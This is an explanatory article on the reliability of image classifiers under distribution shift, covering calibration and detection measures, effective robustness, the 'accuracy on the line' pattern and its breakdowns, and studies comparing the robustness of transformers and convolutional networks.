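# How representation learning and model architecture affect the reliability of learned models

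## What do reliability, representation and architecture mean here?

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training an image classifier, for example, means adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Researchers then score the model on a test set, which normally holds further examples from the same source. They cannot tell from a good score how the model will behave when the inputs change, whether its stated confidence is trustworthy, or whether its output will show that an input is unfamiliar. These are questions of reliability. Researchers hope to improve reliability largely through representation learning, which concerns the features a network learns to extract from data, and through architecture, the way its designers build it.

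### From photographs to sketches

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with about 26 million weights. Its training data is ImageNet, 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as goldfish, parachute and acoustic guitar. It picks the right class for 76.1% of ImageNet's own test photographs, according to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). On sketches of the same classes, it scores 24.1%.

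The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set that Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, limited the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant ones by hand. They kept 50 images per class, adding flipped and rotated copies where a class had too few. For a network trained on ImageNet, new photographs from the ImageNet source are in-distribution (ID), the sketches are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two is a distribution shift. Such shifts commonly cause large drops in accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), a study of image models trained on captions, found that ordinary ImageNet-trained models typically lose more than half of their accuracy on five shifted test sets.

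A model can also be confident in a wrong label. AlexNet, an older network that scores 12.0% on the sketches, classified an Afghan hound as a mop with a confidence of 0.74. A user who saw only that output would have had no reason to doubt it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hound's fur resembles the head of a mop and that the network relied on such local patterns. They chose the example to demonstrate their own method, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

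Local texture and backgrounds can both be spurious features, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but not in later data. For example, people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can do well on such photographs by recognising water. That classifier will then mislabel a tortoise photographed in the sea.

### How a network computes a representation

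Most classifiers work in two stages. The first, often called the backbone, turns the input x into a vector of features z, which is the representation. The second is a small output layer, which computes one score per class as Wz + b, where W and b are further weights. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest serves as the model's confidence. The output layer uses only z, so if the representation of a sketched hound lies close to those of photographed mops, the sketch will usually get similar scores to the mops.

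The split also lets developers reuse a backbone. They commonly pretrain it on broad data and then adapt it to a task, either by fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, or by linear probing, which trains only a new output layer on frozen features.

The backbone's computation depends on the architecture. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern matches the kernel. Later layers repeat the operation on the outputs of earlier ones while the map of positions shrinks, from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 in ResNet-50. Each of the final 49 positions has 2,048 feature values, and averaging these over the positions gives the representation. Because the same kernels apply everywhere, moving a dog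 to the left in the image produces much the same features, further to the left. This property (translation equivariance) and the preference for nearby pixels (locality) are built into the architecture, so the network does not have to learn them.

A transformer starts with far fewer such assumptions. The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), first cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network maps each patch to a vector, adds a learned code for its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. In each of the self-attention layers that follow, every vector receives a weighted sum of information from all the vectors, with weights that depend on their contents. The final state of the class token is the representation. The network must learn almost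 all spatial relations from data, so the amount of data matters a great deal. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), the model was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets. After pretraining on 14 million images, it still trailed the best convolutional networks, which had learned from about 300 million. When it was also pretrained on 300 million images, its largest version matched or beat them. Language models apply self-attention to tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

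State-space models process a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary, the state h. In the simplest form, h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t and the output is y_t = C h_t, so A and B control how the old state and the current input x_t combine, and C maps the new state to the output. If A, B and C are fixed, the model treats filler and important words alike. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) therefore makes B, C and a step size depend on the current input. The step size controls how much a new element displaces the old state, so the network can process an irrelevant word in a way that barely changes the state. Attention stores the whole context and needs more memory as the text grows. A state-space model saves memory by keeping its state at a fixed size, but it cannot recover information that the state fails to keep.

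### Kinds of changed input

Sketches are only one way inputs can differ from the training data. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of reliability in large pretrained models, uses dogs to explain the main cases. Suppose a classifier was trained on photographs of dogs. A test set of only terriers is an in-support shift if the training data included terriers, because only the frequency of familiar kinds of input has changed. Drawings of dogs are an out-of-support shift if the training data had no drawings, although the right answer is still "dog". A coyote belongs to none of the training classes, so the classifier should flag it, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or open set recognition. The first name can mislead because, as Tran and colleagues point out, "out-of-distribution" is now used for every kind of shift, including the drawings.

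In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues distinguish natural shifts, where the test set consists of unmodified images such as sketches from the web, from synthetic shifts, where someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for example by adding blur. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carries over little or not at all to natural ones.

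Six test sets recur in this research.

| Test set | Contents | ImageNet classes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a close repeat of the original collection procedure | 1,000 | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | Natural |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 200 | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Images that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 | Natural, but filtered |
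| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 113 | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression | 1,000 | Synthetic |

ImageNet-V2, from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), is the mildest of these test sets. People do about equally well on it and on the original test set, so harder pictures alone cannot explain a model's drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 scores 0.0% on ImageNet-A, but only because the dataset consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which gives any other network an advantage. Papers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error, where lower is better and AlexNet's error is set to 100. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on this measure.

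An adversarial perturbation is a synthetic change designed to make the model err. The attacker searches for a change to the pixels that does this, within a fixed limit that keeps the change small. One limit that Taori and colleagues used allows each pixel value to move by at most 2/255 of its range, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 levels. Random noise of that size would rarely cause an error. The attack works because it follows the model's gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to increase the error.

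### Measuring confidence and detection

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being correct. If a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.7 to a thousand predictions, about 700 of them are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into m bins B_1 to B_m according to their confidence and averaging the gaps:

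ECE = Σ_i (|B_i| / n) × |accuracy(B_i) − confidence(B_i)|

Here |B_i| is the number of predictions in bin i, and confidence(B_i) is their average confidence. For example, suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If it gets 48 of the 60 right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. If it gets 26 of the 40 right, its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then (60/100) × 0.10 + (40/100) × 0.05 = 0.08.

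The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE falls to 0.04, because the overconfident and underconfident groups partly cancel. Minderer and colleagues warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased, and they checked their own results against several variants. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins therefore mean little.

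Detection tasks need another measure. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, for example by giving higher scores to inputs the model classifies with lower confidence, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more coyotes but also wrongly flags more dogs. The ROC curve plots the share of coyotes caught against the share of dogs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under it (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen coyote gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen dog. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 and 0.70 on two dogs, and 0.80 and 0.40 on two coyotes. The coyote has the lower confidence in three of the four possible coyote-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

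### Several properties under one name

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A classifier that gave each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Squaring all of a model's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the inputs stays the same, but could ruin its calibration. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction applied after training, changes calibration but not accuracy.

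For this reason Tran and colleagues assess reliability, a term they borrow from engineering, by whether a model does well in three areas at once rather than by a single score. The first is uncertainty, which includes calibration, detecting new classes and handing doubtful cases to a person. The second is robust generalisation, which covers accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. The third is adaptation, or learning from few new examples. They test these areas with ten types of task on 40 datasets, without tuning the model for each task, partly because earlier methods for open set recognition had often improved it but made performance on other tasks worse.

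None of the ten task types involves an adversary, and few studies of architecture examine adaptation. A somewhat different list is therefore more useful for comparing designs: accuracy under distribution shift, calibration, out-of-distribution detection and resistance to adversarial perturbations. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also need to be consistent from one run to the next.

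Results can conflict even within one item on the list. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ordinary supervised models with CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. The supervised models did better on most of the shifted test sets, but CLIP did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. One likely reason for the supervised models' lead is that they had trained directly on ImageNet's classes, which all of these test sets share. Some researchers therefore prefer effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

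### Released models and controlled training

Much of the evidence about architecture comes from models that other groups have trained and released. This let Taori and colleagues test 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, a breadth that would be hard to match by training new models. But released models rarely differ in only one respect. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares a CLIP transformer with ResNet-101, a convolutional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet. The transformer is far more accurate under seven natural shifts. However, it was trained on about 400 million captioned images and never on ImageNet's labels, while ResNet-101 was trained on 1.3 million images with class labels, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the architecture.

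Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with the recipe that developers use for transformers: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a different optimiser and heavier alteration of the training images. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the architecture. Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, reaches 81.3%, so about half of its apparent lead over the original ResNet-50 came from the recipe.

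The effect of the training data can be even larger on sketches. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from the same paper, scores 38.2% on ImageNet-Sketch after training on ImageNet, and 51.6% after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and fine-tuning on higher-resolution images. The architecture and number of weights stayed the same, but the data and resolution both changed, so the 13.4-point gain can't be attributed to the data alone.

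Controlled training removes much of this confusion. The experimenter changes one part of the design and retrains the model, keeping the data, the training recipe and the approximate amount of computation fixed. Liu and colleagues turned a ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T, a smaller relative of ConvNeXt-B, through a series of such changes, training the model three times at each step. Enlarging the kernels from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.6%, and removing most of the activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) added another 0.7 points. Repeated runs typically differed by about 0.1 points, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

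Such experiments have limits. The steps build on one another, so a change that helps late in the series might have done nothing at the start. A shared training recipe can also favour one design, and this one came from work on transformers. Liu and colleagues tracked ordinary ImageNet accuracy at each step but tested robustness only on finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how each step affected robustness. ConvNeXt-T scores 33.8% on sketches against 24.1% for ResNet-50, but that ResNet-50 was trained with the old recipe, so the 9.7-point difference combines the effects of the new design and the new training.

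## Does a more accurate model hold up better under distribution shift?

ConvNeXt-T beats ResNet-50 on both ordinary ImageNet photographs and sketches. Its lead on sketches may therefore come from being a better classifier in general, rather than from a design that helps with sketches in particular. To tell which, researchers need to know how much accuracy on shifted data usually rises with accuracy on ordinary data. For many shifts, this relationship is surprisingly regular.

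### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues plotted each of their ImageNet models' accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the ordinary test set. For the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Every model lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but models that did better on the ordinary test almost always did better there too.

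The line is straight only after both accuracies are transformed. Taori and colleagues used the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% accuracy and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% is a larger change on the logit scale than a rise from 50% to 55%. The probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has a similar shape.

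Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models and the probit scale. On a repeat of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line fitted 1,060 models with an R² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years than the training data, it fitted 162 models with an R² of 0.984. The models included transformers, convolutional networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularisation, the number of passes through the data and the share of the training set used, from 1% to 80%. Each change moved models only along the line.

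### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a model deserves credit for robustness only when it beats the prediction. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. *Interpreting CLIP* contains a fit to Taori and colleagues' baseline models, using the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet:

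logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.76 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

A model that scores 76% on ImageNet has a logit of ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.153, so the right-hand side is 0.76 × 1.153 − 1.49 = −0.614. (The slope is also 0.76, by coincidence.) Converting back gives a predicted accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^0.614) = 0.351, or about 35%, on the shifted sets. If the model scores 45% there instead, it has about 10 points of effective robustness. A model with no effective robustness would need about 84.5% on ImageNet to reach 45% on the shifted sets.

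The same calculation works for real models. The accuracies below come from *Interpreting CLIP*, and the predictions from the formula.

| Model | ImageNet | Predicted on shifts | Measured on shifts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 71% | 31% | 31% | 0 points |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 34% | 35% | 1 point |
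| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 80% | 39% | 41% | 2 points |
| ResNet-50, CLIP pretraining, then ImageNet | 76% | 35% | 43% | 8 points |

ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, beats the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by 11 points on the shifted sets. The line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted sets predicts 9 of those points, because ViT-B/16 is also more accurate on ImageNet. The other 2 could partly be rounding error, since the published accuracies are whole percentages. CLIP pretraining, by contrast, raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on the shifted sets well above what the line predicts.

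Effective robustness can increase even when a model gets worse. Suppose a model on the line, with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 35% on the shifts, is changed to answer at random half the time. Its accuracies fall to about 38% and 17.5%. The formula predicts only 13.4% on the shifts for a model with 38% on ImageNet, so the changed model appears to have about 4 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. Here it is −17.5 points.

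The problem also occurs with real interventions. One test set contains groups of video frames that look alike to people, and counts a model as right only if it classifies every frame in a group correctly. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. However, the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that their accuracy on the test was on average 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's.

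Effective robustness also depends on which test data count as ordinary. *Interpreting CLIP* discusses work by Shi and colleagues, who used YFCC-15M, a collection of web photographs, as a reference in addition to ImageNet. With both references, none of the models they examined, including the CLIP models, was significantly more robust than the others.

### What rises above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 86 models whose developers had tried to make them more robust through adversarial training, altered training images or changes to the architecture. On new photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, these models were little or no more accurate than expected of standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Any gain over that expected accuracy is called effective robustness. Effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective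 robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

More training data sometimes helped. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23, so quantity alone can't explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues shrank the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same.

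Interventions help more on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures. Combining two methods for altering training images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. A network with added denoising layers and adversarial training reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7. The change of architecture may have helped, but the training changed too, so the result doesn't show what the layers contributed.

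### Why a line appears, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. Each input is a vector x of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The inputs for each label form a round Gaussian cloud centred on yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit of the accuracy is therefore the ratio in brackets, which measures how strongly the classifier separates the clouds relative to the noise.

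Now let a shift change the centre to αμ + βΔ, where β is a fixed number and Δ a random direction, and the standard deviation to γσ. The new probit is

(α/γ) × old probit + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is nearly zero. Without that term, the equation describes a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier regardless of how its weights were chosen. For example, if α = 0.7 and γ = 1, any linear classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift has about 81.5% accuracy after it.

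The argument requires that the classifier not depend on Δ and that the shift leave the shape of the clouds unchanged. Either condition can fail. Pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which could put a model above the line, and an adversary who picks Δ after seeing the classifier can destroy the trend. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition on real images. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, the line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.44. With noise whose covariance matched that of the images, R² rose to 0.93. The theory predicted this difference, but it covers only linear classifiers on artificial data, so it can't prove why deep networks follow a line.

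Some natural shifts also show no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In Camelyon17, a model classifies microscope images of lymph node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Accuracy on familiar hospitals was almost no help in choosing between models for the new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

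### When better models do worse

On some data, the relationship can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten convolutional networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the output layers, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten networks, output layers that were slightly more accurate on hospitals seen in training tended to be less accurate on a new one.

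The differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained output layers in groups of 24 with a penalty for relying on the same features. This produced a much wider range of models. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy on data from the new hospital first rose and then fell. All the output layers on one backbone used the same representation, so the trade-off came from which of its features they relied on.

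Teney and colleagues explain this through spurious features. They prove that when a linear model uses one more of these features, its ordinary error falls and, if the feature's relation to the label changes enough, its error under distribution shift rises. A model that learns more such features will then score better on the ordinary test but do worse in use.

To explain why large earlier studies had not found this, Teney and colleagues replotted their results using only the output layers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph. The downward trends were no longer visible, and the points formed a vertical band, as in an earlier study of this dataset by Wenzel and colleagues. Teney and colleagues argue that testing many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often rely on similar features. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees,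 on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods and no penalty. They do not claim to know how common such cases are.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy under shift when three conditions combine: the training data contains wrong labels, the models fit those labels perfectly, and there are spurious features. They fine-tuned more than 400 convolutional networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, a deliberately extreme rate.

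Among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, the relationship was positive, even though the misleading clue was still there. It was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower layers kept the networks from fitting every wrong label.

To fit a mislabelled image, a network must find something that sets it apart from correctly labelled images of the same kind. The relevant features can't do this, because they point to the true label, so the network has to use irrelevant ones. These do little harm until a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, a shift makes the classifier get a previously positive prediction wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

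Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. γ measures how directly the average shift works against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any input. C must be at most τγk so that the shift is strong enough to overturn the prediction. With the other quantities fixed, using more irrelevant features increases Γ and makes an error more certain.

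Training on more data can raise ordinary accuracy but lower accuracy under distribution shift, as happened in a simulated linear problem with noisy labels. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. It is unclear how far this applies to real datasets with a few per cent of wrong labels. On a set of coloured digits with a similar misleading clue, ordinary and shifted accuracy stayed positively correlated at low levels of label noise and became negatively correlated only at higher levels.

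### What an average can hide

A positive trend over a whole test set may not hold for every kind of image in it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding images on which better models do worse.

The method starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. A table records which shifted images each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives every image a weight s between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

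corr(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σs)²

The first term is the correlation across models, computed on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to a chosen subset size S, and λ sets how strictly. Only the choice of images changes, not the models.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any of a set of conditions, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the models, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). The positive trend must therefore come from the other 16,433 images.

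An obvious objection is that a search over tens of thousands of images could produce almost any correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks that bear on this:

- They chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The reversal therefore isn't just a result of chance errors by the models used in the search. When the two groups contained entirely different families of architecture, the effect on the X-rays became weaker but did not disappear.
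- Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so making the test set smaller does not cause the reversal.
- Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero. Hard images, or images with randomly wrong labels, would not by themselves give the same result.

These checks answer much of the objection. The search also did not find a large subset with a reversed correlation in every dataset. On PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below had 250 of 3,929 images. In a collection of online comments, the largest such subset had 25,000 of 52,823 comments.

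Still, neither the random subsets nor the difficult ones were chosen by searching for negative correlations. A stricter control would run the same search on unshifted test images, to measure how large a reversal it can find without any shift. The final test used new models but the same images OODSelect had chosen, so it doesn't show whether the reversal would also appear on new X-rays of the same kind.

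The cause is less certain than the pattern. The selected X-rays included more patients in a category of pleural conditions (68%, against 61% in the full collection), which suggests that the two groups differ medically. But hospitals may also label the same condition differently, and a model that had learned one hospital's labeling habits too closely would then do worse elsewhere without relying on any misleading visual feature. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, since a value of −0.60 could go with a fall of ten points or of less than one.

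### What the line implies for new architectures

Most new designs move models along the line, not above it. Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture did not substantially improve robustness beyond what higher ordinary accuracy predicts, and Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion across a wider range of models and shifts. A more accurate architecture is still useful because, where the line holds, it should also do better on the shifted data. But by the formula above, even a model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet would average only about 54% on the five shifted test sets.

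A higher score on sketches is not enough to show that a design is itself robust. Its developers should report accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test sets, and compare the results with a line fitted to models trained on the same data. The choice of shifted test set also matters. ImageNet-A was built from a ResNet-50's errors, and once a model is more accurate than that network, each further point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A modest general improvement can therefore look like a large gain in robustness on that test set.

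Researchers often keep only the version of each model with the best ordinary accuracy, which can also hide real differences between designs. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image backbones by Angarano and colleagues because this selection would have discarded any models that gained accuracy under shift by giving up some ordinary accuracy.

Developers would ideally check which pattern applies before they use a model, but they often have no labels for the new data. Several methods estimate accuracy without them. One uses labelled familiar data to set a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs whose confidence exceeds it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. For now, developers need labelled examples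 from a new setting to find out whether the more accurate architecture is also the better one there.

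## Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

The Vision Transformer appeared in 2020, and within a year several groups reported that it handled shifted images better than convolutional networks. That would make it an exception to the pattern that a new architecture mostly moves models along the line. However, the first comparisons used models that differed in much more than architecture. As researchers removed these differences, they traced much of the advantage to a few parts of the transformer's design that also work in convolutional networks.

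### The first comparisons

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared Vision Transformers and ResNets that other teams had already trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. With 1.3 million, the transformers were less accurate than ResNets of similar size on both corrupted images and renditions (ImageNet-R), and larger transformers did no better than smaller ones. With 300 million, the transformers were more accurate on most corruptions, on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs generally followed the same pattern. The transformers' advantage therefore depended on the amount of training data, and part of it was higher accuracy overall.

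*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared a transformer and a convolutional network with more similar training data and accuracy. The transformer, ViT-L/16, had 305 million weights, and the convolutional network, from the BiT family of enlarged ResNets, had 388 million. Both were trained on the larger version of ImageNet, and they scored 85.2% and 84.7% respectively on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scored 28.1%, 4.3 times the BiT network's score. It also had a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, at 45.5 against 58.3.

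The transformer was still trained differently from BiT. It used the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, while BiT used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no dropout. ImageNet-A also favours the transformer, because it was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and BiT networks are ResNets.

Results depend even on how the test images are prepared. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested a BiT network of the same design and size with two preparation procedures. It scored 27.1% on ImageNet-A with one and 53.1% with the other, compared with about 6.5% in Paul and Chen's figures. Differences that large could easily create or hide a gap between architectures.

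### Matching size and recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had often compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights and a training recipe that lets it learn from ImageNet alone. After 100 passes through the data, DeiT-S scored 76.8% on ImageNet and ResNet-50 scored 76.9%, so a general lead in accuracy could not explain any difference on shifted images.

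The transformer's advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared when the convolutional network used the same activation function or some of the same training methods. With ordinary training, both the transformer, DeiT-S, and the convolutional network, ResNet-50, fell to 0% accuracy under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. Bai and colleagues then trained both on attacked images, which raised DeiT-S to 35.5% and ResNet-50 to 26.4%. The remaining gap came from the activation function. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape that works better with this kind of training. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. Another attack pastes small textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S led 47.7% to 19.7% under this attack, but ResNet-50 reached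 52.4% after training with two of the methods that DeiT-S uses to alter training images.

The results on shifted images were different. Bai and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, a synthetic test set whose images keep their shapes but have their textures replaced. They trained ResNet-50 with the full DeiT-S recipe, then tried its parts separately to find the best combination. The best was SGD, a gradually falling learning rate, random distortions of the training images, and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

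| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

(The ImageNet-C values appear to be plain error rates, not scaled to AlexNet, so they are not comparable with Paul and Chen's.)

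Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe was not the main cause of the robustness gap between transformers and convolutional networks. That holds for ImageNet-A, where the best recipe removed only 3.1 points of the 9.0-point gap. But on ImageNet-C, it removed 5.6 of 9.9 points, more than half.

Another experiment tested whether robustness could be transferred through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. A hybrid model, which fed the output of a small ResNet's convolutional layers into a small transformer, beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but was less robust than DeiT-S.

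When trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 100, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it was now also more accurate on ordinary photographs. Bai and colleagues therefore compared it with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights as DeiT-S and similar accuracy on ImageNet. DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, though its error on ImageNet-C was still 3.0 points lower.

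Bai and colleagues credited the transformer's advantage to its "self-attention-like architectures". Their experiments support a role for the architecture but can't isolate the effect of attention. A transformer also cuts the image into large patches and has fewer activation and normalisation layers than a convolutional network, and the experiments changed all of these features together.

### What attention might contribute

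In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) made a stronger case for attention itself. They first improved a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, ViT-S, step by step. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-C as a share of accuracy on ImageNet, which they call the retention rate.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
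| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 38.8% | 51% |
| + DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56% |
| + squeeze-and-excite layers | 79.8% | 50.1% | 63% |
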